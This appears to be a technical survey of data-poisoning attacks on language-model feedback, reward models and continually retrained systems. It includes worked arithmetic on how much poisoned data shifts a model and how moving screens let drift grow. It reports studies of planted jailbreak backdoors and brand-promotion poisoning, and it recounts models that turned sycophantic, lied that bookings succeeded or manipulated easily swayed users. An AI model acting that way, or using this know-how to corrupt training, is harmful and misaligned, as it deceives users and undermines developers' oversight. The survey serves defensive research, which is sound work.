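An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim can only approve the claim after the model has made it. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, N attempts produce about pN answers to approve. If p is one in a million, the attacker would hardly ever see one. A thumbs-down on a different answer makes that answer less likely, but doesn't let the attacker choose what replaces it.

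But users also write the prompts. An attacker can supply both a true and a false answer in the prompt and have the model choose between them at random. The false answer then appears about half the time, and the attacker approves it whenever it does. This strengthens the false answer to the attacker's unusual prompt, x′. For the attack to matter, it must also strengthen the same answer to an ordinary question, x. For a small training step of size η that raises the answer's probability after x′, the effect on the ordinary question is approximately:

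change in log π(y | x, θ) ≈ η · [ ∇log π(y | x, θ) · ∇log π(y | x′, θ) ]

Each ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely after that prompt. The dot between them is an inner product, which is positive when the directions partly agree. Some agreement is plausible because both prompts concern the same subject and lead to the same words, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to measure it.

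### What one user's ratings could change

Researchers at MIT tested this attack in a 2025 paper. They used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary ratings. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers but could not edit the model's answers.

When an attacker poisoned 200 of 2,000 ratings (10%), the model chose a false claim over a true one 51% of the time in one test and 65% in another, up from 5%. A small group of accounts could submit that many ratings.

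A larger set of experiments used four false financial news stories, including one about an emergency rise in interest rates. The researchers varied the number of poisoned and ordinary ratings and repeated every combination 60 times for each story. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised how often the model chose the false story from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from 32% to 73%. The extra ordinary ratings weakened the attack but did not stop it, probably because they came from unrelated conversations. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

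The researchers also approved code that skipped a security check when connecting to a financial service. Without this check, an eavesdropper could impersonate the service and read or alter the traffic. Training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, raised the model's preference for the insecure version from at most 3% to 53%. When the model wrote its own code, 60% of its answers were insecure.

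### Where the attack was weak

Most of the high figures come from multiple-choice tests, in which the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared statements. A model can favour a false statement over a true one and still almost never produce the false one unprompted. Only 16% of the answers to open questions about the invented facts contained them, even though half of the 10,000 training ratings were poisoned. An outsider could rarely supply that large a share of a developer's ratings.

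The researchers also changed the training settings for the open-ended tests, cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its multiple-choice value and making three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing. A developer who needs the model to write well would have to be similarly cautious, so the multiple-choice figures may overstate the danger to a working chatbot. The insecure code is stronger evidence, because it appeared in answers the model wrote itself.

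The effect under DPO was small. The MIT team compared the methods using the same base model and data and matched the settings as closely as it could, so the training method probably caused much of the difference. Developers do not always disclose which method they use, but a developer that collects individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has more reason to choose KTO.

The team simulated the feedback logs and trained the model only once. It did not attack a live service, where filters might have removed the ratings. In the paper's appendix, some examples of poisoned records keep the attacker's full prompt, but another passage pairs the false answer with a plain question. Training the model directly on the plain question would make the attack easier than it would be for a real user, whose manipulative prompt would normally be in the log.

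These experiments show that the model's outputs changed. The false claims and insecure code needed no trigger, so they were not backdoors. The researchers did not test whether approval of insecure code also made the model careless in unrelated tasks. Such carelessness would have been some evidence of a changed objective.

### Later tests and defences

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the MIT attack. The closest parallel is an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which used DPO to train models with 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. In 10% of the data, the training pairs were poisoned to plant a backdoor that made the models speak negatively of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on the smaller model and 7% on the larger. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers in the training pairs, but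 this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts. The paper suggests that DPO's focus on relative preference may be the reason, which fits the weak DPO result from MIT. The attacker in this test could write whole training pairs, so a user who could only rate responses would probably have done worse.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preferences are also harder for attackers to use than numerical rewards. A preference records only which answer is better, so its effect on the trained model is less direct and harder to predict. The paper's attack flips labels in an existing dataset but cannot add new comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses defence against the same kind of tampering. A chatbot user, by contrast, has no access to other people's ratings but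 fully controls which questions to ask. A defence that corrects flipped labels may therefore fail against someone who also supplies the prompts.

Public leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes, face a similar problem. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends verified log-ins, checks for voters whose choices always help the same model, and measures to stop users from looking through many comparisons and voting only on those that suit them. A developer collecting ratings could adapt all three and also cap each user's influence. But *Leaderboard Hacking* warns that manipulation is still hard to detect when a group divides the votes among its members or a voter manipulates only some votes. Attackers can also skew the result while voting honestly, by choosing prompts on which their preferred model does well.

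### The GPT-4o rollback

Feedback can also shift a deployed model's behaviour without an attack. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

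OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. However, OpenAI's account does not establish that the ratings caused the shift, because it does not separate the effects of the changes.

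The release tests mostly looked good. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but the test's measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped train it. Composer's live tests have the same weakness. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were favourable. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Afterwards it promised to add one and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

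The episode shows that a biased rating signal can change a model's manner across many kinds of conversation, which is closer to a changed objective than any result in the MIT experiments. It does not show that a few attackers could do the same. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the preference for agreeable answers came from ordinary users in general. A small group would struggle to outvote them on the model's overall tone, but would have a better chance on a subject that few honest users ask about.

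### Learning which users are easiest to please

An attacker would also have a better chance if the model treated different groups of users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how ratings can teach a model to do this. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the latest version talked to a second model, which played the users and rated the answers, and the researchers trained the next version on those ratings.

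The simulated users sought support for harmful habits, advice on risky choices, help with bookings or agreement with their politics. The researchers arranged the feedback so that harmful answers could earn approval. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that bookings had succeeded when its booking tool failed, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

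Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while it continued to give the others appropriate advice. Splitting the average reward into two parts shows why so small a group was enough:

E[reward] = q · E[reward | easily won users] + (1 − q) · E[reward | all other users]

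Here q is the share of users who are easily won over, 0.02 in this test. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can raise the first term without lowering the second. A smaller q gives the model fewer examples to learn from but does not change which behaviour that group rewards most. In the earlier Tab example, honest and dishonest users reacted to the same suggestions, so the honest majority held the average down. In this test, the majority's ratings hardly affected how the model treated the minority.

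Safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model learned a subtler harmful behaviour. It stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

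Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When 2% of users were easily won over, the model scored the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully in the therapy-like conversations. A developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that a harmful model was safe.

The model had learned something like a backdoor triggered by a certain kind of user, although nobody had planted it. There is also some evidence of a broader change, because the harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related topics and often to quite different tasks. A general objective of winning approval would explain this, but the researchers tested for it mainly in settings they had built to reward manipulation. The model's sycophancy scores stayed flat, which suggests that the tendency did not extend to everything it did.

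The study used small models that are now old, and its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that their setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result still matters because it requires only that a few real users reward harmful answers. They also suggest that people could deliberately use their ratings to train a model to behave harmfully only towards users with their own profile, though they did not test this with malicious users. An attacker's accounts would need to share a feature that the model could recognise. If fewer honest users had that feature, there would be fewer ratings to correct what the model learned.

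## Corrupting preference data, reward models and graded tasks

Corrupting the reward model is an attacker's most direct way to change the training objective, because the developer then trains the main model to earn high scores from it. Training on a false document teaches a model to imitate that document, but training against a faulty reward model reinforces whatever answers score well, so the error can shape answers to prompts the attacker never saw.

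### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives a single number, r(x, y), to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ is the same function as in KTO and DPO. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising this loss:

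L_RM = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ) ]

The symbols y₊, y₋ and E mean the same as in DPO.

If raters compare the same two answers many times, the best fit has a simple form. Suppose n_A raters choose A and n_B choose B. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share, n_A/(n_A + n_B). Solving for the gap gives:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln( n_A / n_B )

Reward model training treats false comparisons the same as honest ones, so an attacker who adds to n_B changes the gap directly.

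### From scores to behaviour

The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the main model, which researchers call the policy, to maximise:

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_old )

π is the new policy, π_old is the policy before this stage and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. This is the update rule from the first section, with the reward as a negative loss and the divergence as the distance. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, explain that without the penalty the policy tends to collapse into nonsense.

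The best policy under this rule follows from a short argument. For a single prompt, moving a little probability onto an answer y changes the total at a rate of r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)] − λ. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the total. It follows that log[π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)] equals r(x, y)/λ plus a constant, and for any two answers:

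π(A | x) / π(B | x) = [ π_old(A | x) / π_old(B | x) ] · exp( [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] / λ )

Reward errors are dangerous because training divides reward scores by λ. With a λ of 0.1, it multiplies every gap between scores by ten before converting the gap into odds.

### 120 false comparisons among 100,000

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 comparisons, 40 of which concern one subject. All 40 compare the same two answers, A and B, and the raters chose A every time. An attacker adds 120 comparisons of these answers that favour B. The additions make up 0.12% of the enlarged dataset but three quarters of the comparisons on that subject.

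The fitted gap between A and B is now ln(40/120), or about −1.1. With λ = 0.1, the odds of A over B fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000, relative to the old policy. If the old policy chose A over B 99% of the time, the new one would choose B 99.8% of the time.

Even a much smaller majority, of 44 false comparisons to the 40 honest ones, would reduce the odds by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. With λ = 1, the original attack would reduce the odds by only a factor of three, but the model would also learn less from honest raters.

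The usual test of a reward model is how often it agrees with raters. The attack would barely change that rate, because the model would misjudge 40 of the original 100,000 comparisons (0.04%).

The example is simplified in several ways. It treats the scores of A and B as independent of the rest of the dataset, but a real reward model computes all its scores with one set of weights, so what it learns about other subjects also changes the scores of A and B. Real raters seldom compare the same two answers 40 times. The formula would also give an infinite gap before the attack, because nobody had chosen B, but actual training stops while the gap is still finite.

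The example also assumes that training finds the best policy. But a reward, like a user's rating, can only act on an answer the model has produced. If the old odds were a million to one against B, the formula would bring them down to about 17 to one, but a real training run might never produce B and so never reward it. The experiments below suggest that getting the model to produce the answer the attacker wants to reward is often the harder part of the attack.

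### Misleading the reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) consider an attacker whose only access is as a paid rater who also writes some of the prompts. The rater adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. This is meant to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

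The researchers simulated this by altering Anthropic's public dataset of harmlessness ratings and training reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They counted a judgement as correct when the harmless answer scored higher. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the smaller model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

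Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, got a similar result without a trigger. They wanted a model to mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 helpfulness ratings. On average across the six names, the poisoned reward models scored an answer with the wanted mention above the original best answer in 80% to 95% of test pairs, compared with 14% to 67% for clean reward models. As before, the poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary comparisons.

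### Getting the error into the policy

A corrupted reward model does harm only if its errors carry over to the policy trained on it. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, roughly ten times the share needed to mislead the reward model. This threshold was the same for both sizes of policy.

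One reason is that the attacker can neither supply a harmful answer nor approve one during PPO, because the policy writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that human raters disagree so often that the method already has to tolerate many wrong labels. More poison helps partly because it puts more prompts with the trigger into PPO, and each gives the policy another chance to be rewarded for a harmful answer. This depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts for PPO, as the experiment assumed. With separate prompts, the trigger would hardly ever appear there.

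Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when PPO ran over the prompts twice, although the backdoor was still weaker than with 5% poisoning and a single pass. It was also enough when the attack was restricted to one harmful topic, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics.

Once the backdoor took hold, reinforcement learning extended it to topics absent from the poisoned data. Models that had only imitated the same data did not generalise in this way. Without the trigger, the model answered harmful prompts as safely as before, so the result was a broad backdoor rather than a changed objective.

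The policy can also change far more than the reward model's accuracy would suggest. Wang and colleagues tried to make a model's answers longer, which costs users more when a provider charges by the token. In their main test, they reversed the labels on 5% of the comparisons in a safety dataset, choosing ones where the rejected answer was longer, without changing any text or using a trigger.

The clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 42% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50%. Poisoning had only removed the reward model's slight bias towards shorter answers, yet the trained policy's answers grew from 63 to 86 tokens on average, and 73% were longer than the clean policy's answer to the same prompt. When the researchers targeted an exclamatory tone instead, the frequency of exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76%.

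The choice of labels mattered as much as their number. Reversing a random 5% of the suitable comparisons lengthened answers less, to 74 tokens, and nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, from 7.4% to 13.7%. The labels the attackers selected raised that share only to 9.9%. But selecting them required access to the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater or user would not have.

### A policy that promotes a brand

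Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simpler training method called Best-of-N. The policy generates 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. They repeated this for three rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more frequent over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the policy's top-scoring answers at the end.

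By that standard, the attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. In ten of them, all favourable, the mention appeared for at least 95% of test prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared for at most 3% of test prompts.

The failures again show that what the policy already writes matters. The attack worked whenever the policy made the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. Sampling explains why a few percent could be enough. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, a batch of 32 will include at least one about four times in five, compared with little more than one time in four if the chance is 1%.

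That obstacle was easier for the attacker to overcome in this experiment because the poisoned answers were also in the data that the policy imitated before the first round. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to re-rank the poisoned policies' answers, it selected few answers containing the mentions unless most of the answers already contained them. They recommend taking the imitation data and the reward model's training data from different sources, so that one attacker cannot corrupt both the policy's answers and the model that ranks them.

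The most successful of these attacks look like a change of objective, because the policy promoted a company's name without any trigger, sometimes in answers to unrelated prompts. But the researchers measured only mentions in written answers. They did not test whether the policy would also favour the company when comparing products or carrying out a task, as it would be expected to if it had a general aim of promoting the company. A narrower tendency to insert the name into replies would also explain the results.

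### How much poison is enough

Each of these experiments used one or two families of models. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 openly released models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. In one test, 3% of the comparisons taught the model to mention a company or political topic after a trigger. In another, 5% taught it to give worse answers after a trigger.

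Some models were far more vulnerable than others. Averaged over four names, the first attack raised the share of answers containing the target name by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others, so a developer cannot infer a model's resistance from its size. The second attack damaged helpfulness and instruction-following far more than honesty.

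Changing the training method gave limited protection. Fu and colleagues tried five methods on Llama-2-7B and measured how far the trigger lowered scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average drop was 30 points with DPO, 29 with a variant built to cope with wrong labels, and 23 with the most resistant method. Such variants are typically designed for random errors, whereas an attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction.

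The effect grew steeply with the share of poison. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted this formula, where f is the share of answers with the name and ρ is the share of poison:

ln f = 143ρ − 7.4

Each extra percentage point of poison therefore multiplied the mentions by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but their formula only weakly supports this. It implies that 0.1% poison would raise the mentions by about 15%, from a baseline of 0.06% of answers.

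These percentages need not conflict with the pretraining experiments, where a near-constant number of documents was enough. Adding unrelated clean data would not weaken the attack in the worked example either. But an attacker who wants to change the policy on every subject has to outweigh the honest raters on each one, so the amount of poison must grow with the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 theoretical result that the number of added comparisons needed to steer a model to a chosen policy grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

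### Adding up the effect of reversed labels

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* examines how few existing labels an attacker would have to reverse. "Offline" means that the developer collected all the preference data before training began. The paper analyses DPO for log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each answer's probability.

In this setting the effect of reversing a label is unusually easy to calculate. Each comparison pushes the weights towards the preferred answer, with a force that depends on how strongly the policy already favours it. The reversed comparison pushes the opposite way with a different force. But the two forces always add up to the same total, so reversing the label changes the slope of the loss by a fixed amount:

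v = β · [ ψ(x, y₊) − ψ(x, y₋) ]

ψ(x, y) is the list of features of an answer, and β is the DPO setting from the previous section. Since v does not depend on the current weights, an attacker can compute the combined effect of any set of reversals by adding their vectors, without training a model.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights, and let g be the gradient of the clean loss there. The attack succeeds exactly when the vectors contributed by the reversed labels add up to −g. The paper limits the length of each feature vector to 1, so each reversal contributes a vector of length at most 2β, and the attacker must reverse at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels. A more ambitious target usually has a larger gradient and so requires more reversals.

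An attacker who can reverse only K labels cannot reach some targets. If the vectors point in many different directions, they partly cancel when added, and the paper gives conditions under which no choice of K labels can succeed. An attack may also be impossible when these conditions don't hold. Deciding whether any set of reversals will work is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

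In one test on 50 comparisons from the Reddit dataset, both of the paper's search methods found all seven labels in an attack that the researchers had constructed beforehand. The retrained policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's intended policy. The test favoured the attacker, since a solution was certain to exist and seven labels are 14% of the data. The exact formula does not apply to a full language model, where the effect of reversing a label changes as the weights change.

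### When false rewards stay expensive

An attacker might also alter the rewards themselves while a system is learning. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when this is cheap in a linear Markov decision process. This is a simplified model of decisions made in stages, where both the reward for an action and the chances of what happens next depend linearly on a list of features. The reward is:

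r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in state s, and w holds the weight of each feature.

The attacker sees each reward before the learner does and can replace it. The paper calls a problem attackable if, over T rounds, the attacker can make the learner follow the attacker's policy in nearly all of them while the total size of the changes to the rewards grows more slowly than T. The attacker therefore needs to change the rewards very little once the learner has adopted the policy. That would matter in continual learning, where small changes could keep a system following the attacker's policy for years.

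To find out whether such an attack exists, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues search for a false set of weights, w′, of limited size. Under w′, the attacker's chosen action must lead to more total reward than any alternative in every state the attacker's policy visits. The chosen actions must keep their true rewards, so that the attacker doesn't have to alter any rewards when the learner complies. A standard optimisation program finds the largest margin by which the chosen actions can beat the alternatives. If that margin is positive, an attack that needs little reward corruption exists. Otherwise, at least one ordinary learning algorithm will resist.

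A case with a single decision, between actions A and B, shows the difference. Suppose the actions share one feature, with a value of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and its true weight is 1, so A earns 1 and B earns 0.5. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B must leave B's reward at 0.5, which fixes the weight at 1, so the learner still prefers A. The attacker could falsify rewards in every round, but the total corruption would keep growing. If A and B instead have separate features, the attacker can lower A's weight to zero without affecting B, and the attack needs little corruption.

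The researchers tested their predictions on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards instead of forwards. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers first trained a system to describe them with linear features. Where the theory predicted that an attack would need little corruption, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of trials. Where it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of trials. The same task could be classed as vulnerable or resistant depending on the features the system had learned, and the theory's guarantees do not cover the original task.

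The result is only suggestive for preference data, because Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues did not study language models or human comparisons. In the worked example, A and B had separate scores, which is the vulnerable case. In a real reward model they would share features with thousands of other answers, and honest comparisons of those answers might limit how far poisoning shifts their scores. An attacker would then do best to target a subject whose features rarely appear elsewhere.

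### Tasks graded by a program

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one such training method as essentially robust to preference poisoning, because it uses no outside preference labels. But outsiders may still supply the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 poisoned tasks, around 2% of the training set, were enough to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The attack left the checker untouched and hardly changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

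## How small corruptions add up over many updates

In most experiments so far, researchers poisoned a dataset and trained a model on it once. In continual learning, an attacker can poison many updates, each of which starts from the model the previous one produced. The effects may add up or fade, depending largely on whether the distribution of clean data stays fixed or shifts along with the model.

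### An illustration with a single number

A made-up example shows the difference. The model is one number, θ, and both θ and all the clean data start at 0. Each update moves θ a tenth of the way to the mean of the new batch, as in the one-weight model from the first section with λ = 9. An attacker supplies 5% of every batch and knows the current value of θ. The developer rejects any item more than 3 units from θ, so the attacker places every poisoned item exactly 3 units above it.

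In a simple example, a model estimates the average of its training data, starting at 0 and moving a tenth of the way towards the mean of each new batch. The clean data average 0, but an attacker controls 5% of each batch and places those points 3 above the model's current estimate. The first batch has a mean of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so the model moves to 0.015. If the clean data stay at 0, they pull the model back harder the further it moves, while the pull of the poisoned points stays the same. The two pulls balance at about 0.16, and the attacker cannot push the model past that point however long the attack lasts.

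Even clean data can depend on the model. Programmers accept an assistant's suggestions, and its coding patterns then appear in the code they work on next. People publish text that a chatbot drafted, and crawlers collect it. Users who dislike a change may leave, so later ratings come from those who don't mind it. In each case, a shift in the model causes a smaller shift in the same direction in the clean data.

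Let ε be the share of poison, R the distance the screen allows, η the fraction of the way the model moves at each update, and f the fraction of the model's shift that the clean data follow. The clean items are then at fθₜ and the poisoned ones at θₜ + R, so the batch mean is:

mₜ = (1 − ε)fθₜ + ε(θₜ + R)

The model moves by η(mₜ − θₜ), which simplifies to:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η[ εR − (1 − ε)(1 − f)θₜ ]

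The first term in the brackets is the attacker's push, which is the same at every update. The second is the pull of the clean data. The model settles where they are equal:

θ* = εR / [ (1 − ε)(1 − f) ]

If the clean data don't follow the shift at all (f = 0), this gives 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. If they follow 90% of it (f = 0.9), this gives 0.15/0.095, or about 1.58, which is ten times as far.

The drift also takes longer. Each update multiplies the remaining distance to θ* by 1 − k, where k = η(1 − ε)(1 − f), so the model covers half of that distance in ln 2 / [−ln(1 − k)] updates. For f = 0.9, k is 0.0095 and covering half the distance takes about 73 updates. If the clean data follow the model completely (f = 1), they no longer pull it back, and it moves 0.015 per update without limit. After 200 updates the model is at 3 and the attacker's items are at 6, twice as far out as the screen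 would have allowed at the start.

This can happen because the screen moves with the model. If the developer instead centres the screen on a fixed reference, here the original value of 0, no poisoned item above 3 can pass. The push then weakens as the model approaches 3 and stops there. By the same algebra, the model settles at εR / [1 − (1 − ε)f].

| Share of the shift that clean data follow | Screen centred on the current model | Screen centred on the original value |
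|---|---|---|
| None | Settles at 0.16, half-life 7 updates | Settles at 0.15, half-life 7 updates |
| 90% | Settles at 1.58, half-life 73 updates | Settles at 1.03, half-life 47 updates |
| All | Moves 0.015 per update without limit | Settles at 3, half-life 138 updates |

The fixed screen makes little difference unless the clean data also shift, in which case it makes a large one. However, it would also reject clean data that had legitimately moved more than 3 units.

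The step size η does not appear in the formula for θ*, so a heavier penalty on change, which limited the attacker's effect in a single update, only delays the drift when the attack continues. The length of the delay depends on how often the model is updated. Making 73 updates takes about 15 days on Composer's five-hour cycle and would take six years on a monthly one.

The result is also very sensitive to f. If the clean data followed 99% of the shift instead of 90%, the model would settle at about 15.8, with a half-life of about 730 updates. A developer would find it hard to tell these cases apart, because users' habits change for many reasons besides the model.

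Comparing each version with the one before it would not reveal much either. Suppose every batch has 100 items and the clean ones have a standard deviation of 1. Chance alone then moves the model by about 0.01 per update, not far below the attacker's 0.015. If the clean data follow the model completely, the attacker moves it by 1.5 units over 100 updates, while chance moves it by only about 0.1 because the random steps partly cancel out. The attack is therefore much easier to detect by comparing the latest version with an old one.

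A language model has billions of weights rather than the single parameter θ, a text filter cannot measure distance along one line, and few attackers know a model's current state exactly. θ could represent anything from the probability of one answer to the strength of a general preference, so the arithmetic covers changes in both outputs and objectives. Researchers have studied much the same process in simpler learning systems, some of which they tested on real data.

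### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

Security researchers encountered the problem in systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Traffic patterns change, so operators retrain these systems regularly, and anyone who sends traffic contributes to the training data.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector of unusual network traffic based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The detector treated traffic that fitted four such patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic did not fit them. Their data came from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs, and included 2,016 measurements a week for each of 54 links.

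An attacker wants to flood one route with traffic without setting off the alarm. The attacker has taken over the hub where the route begins and spends the week before the flood adding junk traffic in irregular amounts. The detector trains on that week's traffic and learns to treat large swings on this route as normal.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic along the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. In the slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues named Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the junk traffic a little each week. The advantage was that no week differed much from the one before. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker an even chance of going unnoticed. That compounds to about 16% above the original level, so the higher success rate is partly due to the larger amount of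 poison.

Teaching the detector more patterns did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller paper the following year, tested several poisoning techniques against the same kind of detector and presented a defence.

This is good evidence that poisoning in small weekly steps can work against a system that retrains on real traffic, although the researchers added the junk to recorded data rather than attacking a live network. The attack is closer to changing the detector's output than its objective, because the detector still checked for anomalies and missed them on only one route.

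### How far the attacker can get

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attack can go. Their detector stores the average of past data, called the centroid, and accepts a new item if it lies within a fixed radius of it. Each accepted item then shifts the centroid. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious item that lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centroid, and can add data but not alter existing data.

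The best strategy is the one in the illustration. The attacker places every item at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious item. How quickly this works depends on the detector's memory. Measured in radii, the shift D after i poisoned items, if the attacker supplies all the new data, is:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) for a detector that remembers everything

D = i/n for a detector with a fixed memory of n items

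If an anomaly detector gives equal weight to all the data it has ever received, each new item counts for less than the last, and the number of poisoned items an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to shift it. With 100 items in the initial training set, shifting the detector by three times the radius of the region it accepts as normal takes at least 1,909 poisoned items. It takes 300 if the detector's memory is fixed at 100 items. But a detector that never discards old data also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of continual learning.

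In simulations, the attack still progressed steadily when the detector discarded the old item most similar to each new arrival. With high-dimensional data, it progressed faster than against the plain average, even though this rule seems safer because it keeps the remaining data varied.

The defender is better off if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data, because the expected shift then never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii. For 5% poison and a radius of 3, this limit is 0.16, the same as in the illustration with fixed clean data. An attacker who needs to shift the detector by a whole radius must supply at least half of all the data, however many updates the attack lasts. A simulation with 5% poison and 500,000 updates closely followed the predicted curve.

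The proof of this guarantee assumes that clean items come from one fixed distribution centred on the detector's starting point, which corresponds to f = 0. But Kloft and Laskov give detectors a limited memory because real traffic changes. The cap may still hold relative to the moving average of honest data if the traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the detector, but if honest data change in response to the model, the cap rises and eventually disappears. Network traffic is unlikely to follow a detector, whereas users of a chatbot or coding assistant respond to it all the time.

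Kloft and Laskov also deal with a second way for the cap to fail. As the accepted region moves, some honest items fall outside it, and the attacker's share of what remains goes up. They therefore suppose that the operator restores a safe earlier version whenever the detector rejects more than a share α of honest items. The cap becomes:

[ ν + α(1 − ν) ] / [ (1 − ν)(1 − α) ]

With 5% poison and a 1% limit on false alarms, this is 0.063 radii, only slightly above the 0.053 in the simpler case. To apply the rule, an operator must recognise honest items, for instance from a trusted reference set. Experiments on recorded web requests and real exploits agreed closely with the theory.

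### Attackers who plan ahead

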